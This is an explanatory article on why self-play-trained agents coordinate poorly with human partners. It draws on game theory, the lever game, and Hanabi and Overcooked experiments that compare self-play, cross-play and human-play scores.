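# Why agents trained by self-play fail to coordinate with people

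## Why does self-play work in competition and fail in cooperation?

In self-play, a computer program learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself and adjusting its play according to the results. This method has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than the best human players. But in cooperative games, where the players win or lose together, a program trained this way can reach a near-perfect score with its own copy as teammate and then play badly with a person, even one who knows the game well. A self-driving car or household robot that had practised only with copies of itself would have the same difficulty.

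### Policies, rewards and equilibria

An agent is a program that observes a situation and acts in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a more or less random policy, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. In self-play, copies of the same agent fill every role in the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a simple way to do this in symmetric two-player contests, where the program swaps the two sides in its description of the board so that a single policy can move for either player.

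Given a simulator, self-play can generate unlimited training data, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. This makes self-play attractive, but it also fixes whom the agent practises with, and those partners may behave quite unlike anyone the agent meets afterwards.

The main alternative to self-play is to learn from people. Behaviour cloning does this by using supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a classification task, with the situation as input and a probability for each possible action as output. The cloned policy reproduces human habits, including mistakes. Behaviour cloning also needs recordings of human games, while self-play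 needs only the rules and the reward.

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) notes that if self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed policy of the other player. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria, and how much that matters depends on whether the players compete or share a reward.

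### The guarantee in two-player competition

In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other side's loss. Write u(x, y) for the agent's average payoff when it follows policy x and its opponent follows policy y. The agent wants this number high and the opponent wants it low. Suppose self-play has found an equilibrium (x\*, y\*) that pays the agent v. Because y\* is the opponent's best response to x\*, no other opponent policy can push the agent's payoff any lower. So for every policy y,

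u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) = v.

An agent playing x\* averages at least v against a champion, a beginner or someone moving at random, without knowing which it faces. No policy can guarantee more, because none averages more than v against y\*. Game theorists call x\* a maximin policy because its worst-case payoff is as high as possible.

The same reasoning shows that having several equilibria is not a problem in a two-player zero-sum game, where they all have the same value, v. Suppose one training run ends at the equilibrium (x₁, y₁) and another at (x₂, y₂), with quite different styles of play. When x₁ meets y₂, the first player gets at least v, because x₁ guarantees it, and at most v, because y₂ allows no more, so the payoff is exactly v. Agents from separate runs therefore do as well against each other as against their own copies, and a style that no person would recognise does not put an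 agent at a disadvantage.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how modest the guarantee is. Choosing each hand at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody, including a person who always plays rock, whom an observant player would beat every time. An equilibrium policy ignores the opponent's weaknesses, but in competition the guarantee still holds.

The guarantee holds only if self-play converges and there are exactly two players. *Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof of convergence for zero-sum games in which both players see everything, but warns that policies may cycle instead in games with hidden information, such as poker. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) gives a three-player voting game in which everyone chooses 0 or 1. The players are in equilibrium if all three choose 0 or all three choose 1. An agent that learned 0 in self-play forfeits its equal share if both opponents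 have settled on 1, although the game is zero-sum and its policy belonged to an equilibrium. Self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker even though no theorem guaranteed that they would play well. In Leduc poker, a small test version of the game, MacQueen and Wright found that self-play reaches policies in a region where the three-player game nearly splits into separate two-player contests, which they offer as an explanation.

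### A mistake helps an opponent and hurts a partner

A common-payoff game gives all players the same reward. The definition of equilibrium is unchanged, but the inequality turns round. The training partner's policy y\* is still a best response to x\*, only now the partner is trying to raise the agent's payoff, so for every other partner policy y,

u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*).

Competitive self-play prepares an agent for its worst opponent, so its score against any other opponent will be at least as high as in training. In cooperative self-play, the agent learns to play with its best possible partner, and its score with a new partner will be the same or lower.

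How far an agent's payoff can fall with new players depends on the game. MacQueen and Wright define vulnerability as the payoff in training minus the lowest payoff the agent could get with new players from a specified set. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has zero vulnerability. In their contrasting example, two players each choose action a or b, and each gets 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. One player has learned a and the other b, each from a partner who learned the same action. Both policies earned the full payoff in training and both belong to an equilibrium, but together they earn 0, so the vulnerability is 1, the entire payoff.

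Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, then a human does the same, and the path they take determines the agent's payoff. In the competitive tree, the human wants that payoff to be low. The agent goes right because the human's best reply, left, would still give it 3, more than it expects from going left. The human mistakenly goes right, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want the payoff to be high. The best path, left and then right, gives 8, so the agent goes left. The human mistakenly goes left too, and both receive 1, the worst payoff in the tree.

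If the human errs with probability p, the agent's average payoff from its chosen move is 3 + 4p in the competitive tree and 8 − 7p in the cooperative one. The competitive agent can ignore p and still average at least 3, but the cooperative agent's best move may depend on p. Suppose, for illustration, that its other branch guaranteed a payoff of 5. Going left would then be better only if p were below 3/7, or about 43%. The value of p depends on how people play, so the agent can't work it out from the rules of the game and has to get it from another source.

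### The lever game

In the cooperative tree, a player made a mistake, but coordination can also fail when nobody does. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn a point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, they can do no better than choose at random and match one time in ten. In a second version of the game, one lever pays 0.9 points and the other nine still pay 1.

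Both players pulling the same lever is an equilibrium, even for the lever with the smaller reward, because a player who switches to a different lever earns nothing. Self-play settles on one of these ten equilibria through positive feedback. A lever gives a reward only when both players pull it, and the partner is a copy of the agent, so the lever that the random starting policy happens to favour usually has the highest expected reward. Training makes the agent more likely to pull that lever, which raises its expected reward further, and soon both copies pull it every time. A different random start can lead to a different lever.

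Hu and colleagues ran this experiment with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents earned the full 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Two agents that have each settled on one of nine equally good levers will match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Two agents that both pulled the odd lever would earn 0.9 every time.

Two measures appear throughout the research. An agent's self-play score is the score it gets with the partner it was trained with, usually a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the score agents from separate training runs get when they first play together. Researchers often show the results in a grid that has one row and one column per run, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. Choosing the 0.9 lever lowers the self-play score by a tenth of a point but gives a cross-play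 score eight times as high as the alternative. Hu and colleagues observe that methods which use self-play to maximise the team's score would never choose that lever.

An agent would not drift towards the 0.9 lever by small steps either. Suppose two strangers follow the same policy, pulling the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picking one of the other nine at random. Their average payoff is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9. This is 0.11 at q = 0 and 0.9 at q = 1, but it falls to just under 0.10 at q = 0.1 and stays below its starting value until q passes about 0.22. The first small steps therefore leave both strangers worse off.

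The odd lever stands out because of what Hu and colleagues call symmetries. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of its situations, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards as they were. Exchange any two of the full-value levers and the game is the same game; there are 362,880 ways of shuffling the nine. Exchange one of them with the 0.9 lever and the game has changed. Symmetry breaking means choosing one among several options that the rules treat alike. Copies that train together break the symmetry together. Agents in separate runs break it separately, and nothing makes their choices agree. Pulling the 0.9 lever breaks no symmetry, so anyone who reasons from the rules alone can arrive at it. (Other-Play, the training method that the paper proposes, looks for policies of this kind.)

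Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner at the first meeting, without joint practice. Hu and colleagues use the term in a strict sense, where the partner is an agent that someone else has trained separately for the same purpose. The 0.9 lever is the answer to that strict problem, but it may not be the answer when the partner is a person.

### Conventions, and codes that cross

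An agreed lever is a small convention, which is a regularity that solves a coordination problem only because the partners share it. A different regularity would also have worked. Lerer and Peysakhovich formally define two conventions as incompatible when each is an equilibrium but the combination, with one player following the first and the other following the second, is not. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because the players can follow policies from different equilibria without loss. *ConventionPlay* (2026) more practically judges compatibility by score alone, and identifies the conventions in a set of agents from the grid of their cross-play scores. It also allows that some conventions score much higher than others, so partners who share a convention may still score poorly.

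Conventions do more damage when they carry information. MacQueen and Wright trained agents on Tiny Hanabi, a toy version of Hanabi, the cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. In their version, hand A or hand B is dealt with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 sends one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 then each choose a or b, and all three players earn 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, so two codes work equally well.

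Of 30 runs of a standard self-play algorithm from different random starts, some converged to one code and some to the other. When players from mismatched runs played together, the loss was about 1, again the whole payoff. If player 1 uses one code and both listeners use the other, the listeners are wrong on every deal. If the listeners use different codes from each other, they never agree, and every deal again scores 0. Listeners who tossed coins would be right a quarter of the time. If the 30 runs had divided evenly between the codes (the paper does not give the split), a team of three players from three random runs would do no better on average.

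In a third case, which looks more like ordinary life, Lerer and Peysakhovich had ten agents steer through a grid to their goals, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. Separate training runs produced two incompatible conventions about which side of the road to drive on. Agents scored well with their own group but worse when they joined a group with the opposite convention.

Self-play does not always fail without this guarantee, however. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a cross-play test of simulated driving agents, with five trained separately for each setting. For every pair of cities in the study, the agents drove about as successfully with partners from other runs as with their own copies. Perhaps the task has few choices that depend on convention, though the cross-play figures alone are not enough to explain the result. The test also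 does not establish that the agents would coordinate with human drivers, because their partners were all trained by the same method.

### What people use and the formal game leaves out

People can coordinate with strangers even when the rules give them no reason to prefer one choice over another. The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples by asking acquaintances and students questions. In the best-known one, two people must meet in New York on a given day but have not agreed on a place or time. The American Economic Association recounts that many of his students chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such answers focal points.

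*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) reports results from several of these questions. In one, two players had to name the same side of a coin. Heads was chosen by 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other, even though a match on tails would have paid the second group more. In another, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people in the three roles wrote them alphabetically. If one person were drawn at random from each role, all three would have written ABC about 55% of the time, whereas random orders would agree once in 36. The samples were small and informal, but economists have since repeated such questions under controlled conditions with money at stake.

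Schelling asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner, without talking, by writing down claims totaling no more than that, and 36 claimed $50. He then asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax bill, again without talking. Most (7 of 10 with the lower income and 5 of 6 with the higher) split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. He points out that the two problems have the same logic, apart from the size of the sum. The incomes don't affect anyone's payoff and only make one answer conspicuous. When he added details of family size and spending habits to the tax question, most people went back to an equal split. An agent trained by self-play on the rules and rewards alone would have faced the same problem all three times and had no reason to answer differently.

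Focal points usually rest on labels that mean something to both players because of a shared background, but Hu and colleagues' version of zero-shot coordination assumes that no such labels exist. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* that the standard mathematical description of a cooperative game also leaves them out. It defines an action only by its effect on the reward and on what happens next, and doesn't record features such as whether the action involves something red. A person who wants strawberries and cannot speak might wave a red hat, but an agent trained by ordinary self-play, they write, would be as likely to wave it for blueberries.

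So the best lever to pull with a stranger who knows only the rules may be the wrong one to pull with a person. If the levers carry numbers, for example, 60% of people might pull number 1, while 20% notice the 0.9 lever and pull that. With these people, lever number 1 earns 0.6 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.18. Other percentages would change the answer. The calculation is easy once the percentages are known, but they can't be worked out from the unlabelled game.

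### Three causes of failure

A self-play agent that does badly with a person may be suffering from any of three separate problems, or from all of them together.

Coordination can fail because the agent and the person follow incompatible conventions. The lever game isolates this cause because it has only one situation, which every agent has practised thousands of times, and neither player makes an error. A single message before the game would help the players choose the same lever, whereas more skill on either side would not.

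A person may create situations that the agent never encountered in training. A self-play agent learns only from the positions that it and its copy produce, and as the two improve, they reach a narrower range of positions. Outside that range, a neural network's output is more or less arbitrary. If a person puts a pan down in an odd place, the agent may stall or repeat itself, even when the right move is obvious and doesn't depend on any convention. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch with training distributional shift. It can also be a problem in competition, because the zero-sum theorem covers only a policy that is correct everywhere, and a trained network may not be. Carroll and colleagues suggest that competitive agents succeed despite this because their human opponents' mistakes help them.

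The agent's policy may also depend on the partner playing optimally. This is the fault in the cooperative game tree, where the agent could see the whole tree and only one path led to the 8. Saying that a self-play agent "expects" a perfect partner is shorthand, since the agent need not contain any prediction about partners. Training has fitted its policy to a partner that always played toward the 8. A better estimate of how often people err would fix this fault but would not help the two strangers at the levers.

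Researchers have focused on different causes of this failure. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group the agent joins already plays some equilibrium, so the agent only has to find out which one. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption because people are imperfect at the game and often don't play any equilibrium.

The usual tests tend not to separate the causes of failure. A low cross-play score suggests clashing conventions, but in any game longer than one move, an unfamiliar partner also leads the agent into unfamiliar positions, which can lower the score too. Training an agent as a best response to a cloned human policy introduces human conventions, positions and errors all at once, so if the agent then does better with people, it is unclear which of these it had lacked.

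Carroll and colleagues consider whether, in their experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, training with a partner cloned from human play may have helped only because the clone behaved more erratically and so exposed the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They think this is unlikely, and their better argument comes from a planning program that recalculates the best joint plan after every move. No position is unfamiliar to such a planner, yet its score still dropped sharply when it was paired with a human clone. This suggests that unfamiliar situations don't fully explain the loss in score, though they could still explain much of it for agents that learn by self-play. Carroll and colleagues concede that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

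## What happens when people play Hanabi with a self-play agent?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Teammates can tell each other about their cards only through a limited number of hints, so the score depends heavily on how players interpret each hint. This makes the game a good test of what happens when teammates follow different conventions. Researchers have used it to compare how well a self-play agent plays with a copy of itself, with agents from other training runs, and with people.

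### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players, and four cards in larger games.

On each turn a player hints, discards or plays. To hint, a player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand ("your first and third cards are red"). At least one card must match, and the hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A player can play a card without knowing what it is. The card stays on the table if it comes next on its stack; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, loses its third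 life, or has taken one more turn each after drawing the last card.

Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Many researchers instead let the team keep the points it has made, so scores reported under different rules may not be directly comparable.

A team has too few hints to describe every card fully. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) puts the maximum at 29 per game: eight from the starting tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs both the colour and the rank to know a card completely. One hint can cover several cards, but teams still run out of tokens.

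### Why the literal hint is not enough

Bard and colleagues give an example from a four-player game in which three of the players, Ann, Ben and Cara, take their turns in that order. The red stack is still empty, so Ben can play the red 1 in his hand. He also holds a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has a 1. If Ann points out his 1s, he won't know which to play, so she tells him instead that one card is red.

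Ben learns very little from the literal meaning of the hint. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so if he can see no other red cards, his card has a 30% chance of being playable. But Ann would have had little reason to use a token on that card if he couldn't play it, so he plays it. He may also work out that he holds a useless 1 elsewhere in his hand, since Ann told him the colour rather than the rank.

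Ben's inference is an application of Bayes' rule. Write h for a hand he might hold, m for the hint, and π(m | h) for the probability that Ann, following her policy π, gives that hint when he holds that hand. Then

P(h | m) = π(m | h) P(h) / Σ π(m | h′) P(h′),

where P(h) is his estimate before the hint and the sum runs over all the hands he might hold. If Ann's choice has nothing to do with whether the card is playable, the 30% stands. If she hints at a single red card only when it is playable, the figure rises to 100%. Her words are the same in both cases, and Ben needs the right idea of her policy to know which figure applies.

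Experienced players go further with a move they call the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cara that she has a 2. Cara may take it for the white 2, which the team needs next. Ben can see that it is the red 2, and that playing it now would lose the team a life. Ann would not set Cara up to fail, so the best explanation for her hint is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays that card without having had a hint about it, Cara then plays her red 2, and the team has played two cards using one hint token.

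People benefit greatly from such reasoning. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) found that 5.3% of plays failed in games between pairs of people on a public Hanabi site, compared with the 31.4% predicted from the literal content of the hints.

### How people build and teach conventions

Bard and colleagues observe that first-time players already point out playable cards, and that their teammates confidently play cards they have only partial information about. A group may then develop conventions through habit or agree on them formally, according to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020). One common convention is to discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest.

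In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls learning the game at a summer mathematics camp, where the players had little strategy. They played from left to right, took a hint to mean "play all", and used a rough form of the finesse. Chen later joined the H-Group, an online club that started in February 2016. Its members agree on conventions at the beginning of a game, and they wrote them down as the list grew. The club's beginner's guide first explains the "chop", the oldest card that no one has given a hint about. It then distinguishes play clues, which mean that a card is playable, from save clues, which mean that a teammate should keep a card. Experienced members use only these basics with newcomers, and the H-Group's *learning path* adds further conventions over many practice games.

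Human conventions can clash too. At Chen's camp, a player who received a save clue would have played the card and probably lost a life. But people can often work out the reason for an unfamiliar hint, because most human conventions build on the question Ben asked about Ann. Bard and colleagues note that players' written guides often explain a convention by going through what each player would believe and intend.

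The highest scores come from conventions that use hints as a numerical code. HatBot, a program with hand-written rules for five players, assigns a number to each move it might recommend. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for all four teammates, takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and picks the hint that stands for that remainder. Each teammate can see the other three hands, so it works out their numbers and subtracts them to find its own. The player can therefore recommend moves to all four teammates with one hint, regardless of what the hint reveals about colour or rank. In the comparison by Bard and colleagues, a program that uses a related code averaged 24.89 points in five-player games. They think people could learn HatBot's code but would not find it intuitive, and that the related code takes too much bookkeeping for people to use. The team's score does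 not reward conventions for being easy for people to follow.

### The Hanabi Challenge

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark because most games in which computers had beaten people were two-player contests. They released a free simulator and set two challenges. The first is to reach a high score through self-play. In the second, ad-hoc team play, an agent has to play with unfamiliar teammates after seeing ten games they played among themselves.

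Self-play agents score far better with the partners they trained with than with new ones. One method produced a two-player agent that averaged 22.73 points after 20 billion steps of training. When researchers paired the method's ten best separately trained agents with one another, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any new partner. The agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play.

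A second method, Rainbow, instead produced nearly the same strategy in every run. Its agents mostly used rank hints to mean that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that the runs were similar partly because the agent remembered only the last move, which left it few strategies to choose from. Rainbow also scored lower, at 20.64.

### A stronger self-play agent and its siblings

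Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, improved the self-play score by making hints easier to learn from. During training, an agent sometimes acts at random to discover better moves, so its partner in Hanabi can't tell a deliberate hint from a random one. Their method, SAD, shows the partner both the move the agent made and the move it rated best. After training, the random moves stop and the two are always the same, so the agents no longer need the extra information. The best of 13 two-player runs averaged 24.01 points and reached a perfect 25 in 52% of games. Hu and Foerster claimed a record only for the self-play challenge. SAD helps training partners learn what each other's hints mean, but it doesn't make those hints easier for anyone else to understand.

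Hu and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced the lever game. They trained 12 SAD models, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and paired every model with every other for 10,000 games. The models averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the others. Leaving out the worst model raised the second average only to 3.02.

Hu and colleagues counted how each agent responded to each hint over 1,000 games to find out what the hints meant. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hints the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second takes the same hint to mean "play your second card". Either convention works well when an agent plays with a copy of itself. When these two play together, they misunderstand each other even though every hint is literally true. If the first agent sees that its partner's first card is useless and gives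 the hint, the partner plays a different card, which may well lose them a life. On the opening turn only the 1s can be played, so a card picked blindly fails 70% of the time. If the second agent gives the hint, the first may discard the only 5 of some colour.

The rules treat all five colours alike, so the agents could have used another colour for either message, just as any of the nine equal levers would have earned the full point. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar code, in which "blue" means "play the first card from the left".

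How well the agents play together depends on which ones are paired. Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD models with different random seeds, and these averaged 14.12 when paired with each other, far above the 2.52 averaged by the 12 models in the earlier test. Those 12 also differed in network design, which may account for some of the gap. Yu and colleagues then took 30 agents from three self-play methods and measured how often a new partner would have made the same move as the training partner. Pairs scored higher when the moves matched more often, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. An agent can therefore do well with a new partner that plays much like its training partner and still be unable to play with anyone else.

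### Twenty people and two bots

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play bot and one with a bot trained by Other-Play, a form of self-play that shuffles the colours separately for each player so that agents can't rely on a code tied to one colour. The researchers varied which bot came first and told the participants nothing about either bot's strategy or training. Because some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot. Teams that lost all three lives kept their points.

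With the self-play bot, people averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. With the Other-Play bot, they averaged 15.75 and lost all their lives in 45%. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. Leaving out the ties, a result at least this favourable to the Other-Play bot would come up about four times in a thousand if the bots were equally good.

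The bots would rank the same way under the published rules, where a team that loses all its lives scores zero. Only three games with the self-play bot could then score any points, so its average could not exceed 3.75 even if all three were perfect. People scored 315 points in total with the Other-Play bot, and at most 216 of those came from the nine games in which they lost all their lives, so its average would be at least 4.95.

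Hu and colleagues chose the self-play bot from Hu and Foerster's published models for its good cross-play. It was not one of the agents that had averaged 2.52 with their siblings. It scored 23.99 with its own copy and 20.99 with siblings, which differed from it only in their random seed. Although it played well with its siblings, it scored almost fifteen points lower with people than with its own copy.

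Another experiment in the same paper suggests how this can happen. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents each, and agents from different populations scored about 20 points together. But the two populations used colour hints quite differently, and the researchers found the agents hard for a person to play with. The agents scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints, but a person wouldn't know to avoid them. Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people, but their self-play bot shows that it isn't sufficient.

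### Limits of the trial

Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary. Each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the difference of 6.6 points is large enough to rank these two bots for players of this kind. But they tested only one agent from each training method, and another agent trained the same way might have done better or worse. The self-play bot also came from an earlier project with a different training set-up, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference.

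The club members did not play each other, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from their own mistakes. The online pairs in the study by Fukushima and colleagues averaged 20.3 points under scoring that let them keep their points after losing all their lives, but many of those players probably had more practice and shared a published set of conventions. Two club members playing together might have scored no higher than the 15.75 that members averaged with the Other-Play bot. Hu and colleagues also cite an earlier hand-coded agent, designed for human partners, that averaged about 15 points with people, but this was a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough.

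A single game with each bot tests how well people coordinate with it at a first meeting, but doesn't show whether they could have learned the self-play bot's code with practice. Experts might learn it faster, or they might do worse at first because they have firmer expectations about what a hint means. Even the Other-Play agent used colour hints in a way that Hu and colleagues found easy to understand but not typical of seasoned players. Siu, Peña and colleagues later recorded scores and also asked people what they thought of their artificial teammates (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, 2021).

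Researchers also can't tell from the final scores how much of the poor performance came from clashing conventions and how much from positions unfamiliar to the bot. To separate the two causes, they would have to check the games move by move to see whether lives were lost after hints that the person and the bot understood differently.

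## What happens when people play Overcooked with a self-play agent?

In the kitchen video game Overcooked, both players see everything, so they have nothing to signal, and an observer can usually tell what went wrong between them. Hanabi players, by contrast, need conventions because each sees cards that the others can't. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to test how well self-play agents work with people, and it has since become a standard test. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use it to study coordination with new partners.

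### The kitchen

Two players cook in a small kitchen drawn on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns both players 20 points. At every step, both players choose at the same time whether to move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of them. A game lasts 400 steps, and the team tries to serve as many soups as it can.

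Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts. Cramped Room is so small that the players easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup, so the team does best if they divide the work that way. Coordination Ring is a loop, and players who go round it in opposite directions meet head-on. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone, so they have to pass things to each other. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. The fastest method there, which isn't obvious, is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round.

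### Clones as practice partners and as test partners

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing each layout on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 steps long.

They randomly split each layout's games in half and trained a behaviour-cloned model on each half. One model was a practice partner for agents in training, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests.

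Because the clones had so few games to learn from, the researchers gave them a hand-picked description of the grid, such as the positions of the nearest onion and pot, instead of the full grid. The clones still got stuck at times, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone act at random once it had spent three steps in the same place. When paired with themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did much worse in the other two layouts.

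The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents with different partners. One agent learned by ordinary self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which three agents practised in every pairing. Periodically, copies of the best agent with slightly altered training settings replaced the worst. A third, the human-aware agent, practised with the clone. In most layouts it began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents paired with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.

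### Results with the human proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with the partners they had trained with. They scored far lower with the human proxy, and struggled to match the practice clone, which was trained only to imitate people, not to earn reward. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy than either the self-play or the population-trained agents.

Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the proxy was a weaker player than a trained agent. To find out how much was avoidable, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy. It scored less than the self-play agent did with its own copy, because its teammate was weaker. But it scored far more than the self-play agent did with the proxy, and that difference was the avoidable loss, caused by training with the wrong partner. The human-aware agent recovered a good part of this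 loss, although it had trained with a different clone.

A poor model of the partner can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues tested a planning program that searched for the best moves given a prediction of what its partner would do. It played well with the proxy when its predictions came from the proxy. When they came from the practice clone instead, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed all randomness from both players to make the planning feasible, so nothing broke a loop once it began.

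### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues next recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The human-aware agent achieved the highest average score in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some layouts, people scored more with it than pairs of people had scored together.

The type of agent affected the score (analysis of variance, F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01).

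These figures exclude 41 of the roughly 300 games expected from 60 people playing five layouts each. In some of the 41, the person did nothing or the game stopped early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it, since participants knew they were playing with an AI. With every game included, the human-aware agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = .06). The overall effect was also weaker, at F(2, 250) = 4.10. The paper reports p < .01 for this effect, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .018.

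The excluded games could be seen as spoiled data or as a fair sample of how people play with an unfamiliar agent. Either way, the study supports the claim that training with a model that imitates people helps, but less strongly than the headline figures alone would.

### How play broke down

Carroll and colleagues label their observations of the games as speculation. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would stand waiting for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

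In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents stuck to one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for each part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so they and the agents kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent was more flexible. When carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the direction the person had chosen, though when carrying a plate to a finished soup it took the shortest route, even with a person in its path.

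The difference between the agents was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried its soup right and then down to the serving counter, even when somebody was blocking the corner and going down first would have avoided a collision. People noticed the habit and learned to keep out of the corner. The proxy followed a fixed policy, so it could not learn during a game. Human adaptation helped the self-play agent most because it had more odd habits for people to work around.

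The human-aware agent probably also lost some of its advantage when it played with real people. Its practice partner and the proxy came from the same pool of recorded games, so they likely resembled each other more than either resembled a new participant. The practice partner was also a clone that never adapted, so the agent could not learn to benefit from a partner who did. The simulation and the user study are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

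### Were the positions unfamiliar?

Each of these failures has more than one possible explanation. "Always use the top pot" works as a convention between two copies of the agent but fails with a person who doesn't share it. The agent also rarely encountered a half-full bottom pot in training, so it may not have learned what to do next. If so, the clone may have helped just by being erratic, especially since it moved at random whenever it got stuck.

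Carroll and colleagues doubted this partly because population-based training, which should produce more robust agents, failed in much the same way. This is weak evidence because their population had only three agents, which may not have differed much from one another. They all trained together and periodically copied the best of the group. A more direct test would have been to train an agent with a partner as erratic as the clone but unlike a person.

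Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *OvercookedV2*. They first played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online. In Cramped Room, where either player can do every step of the job, they could stop the agents making progress by putting plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down. This also happened with the human-aware agents, so practice with a clone had not prepared them for everything a person might do.

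A toy game shows how failures caused by unfamiliar situations can look like clashing conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice prefers, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners and failed with the others, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random made no mistakes with any partner.

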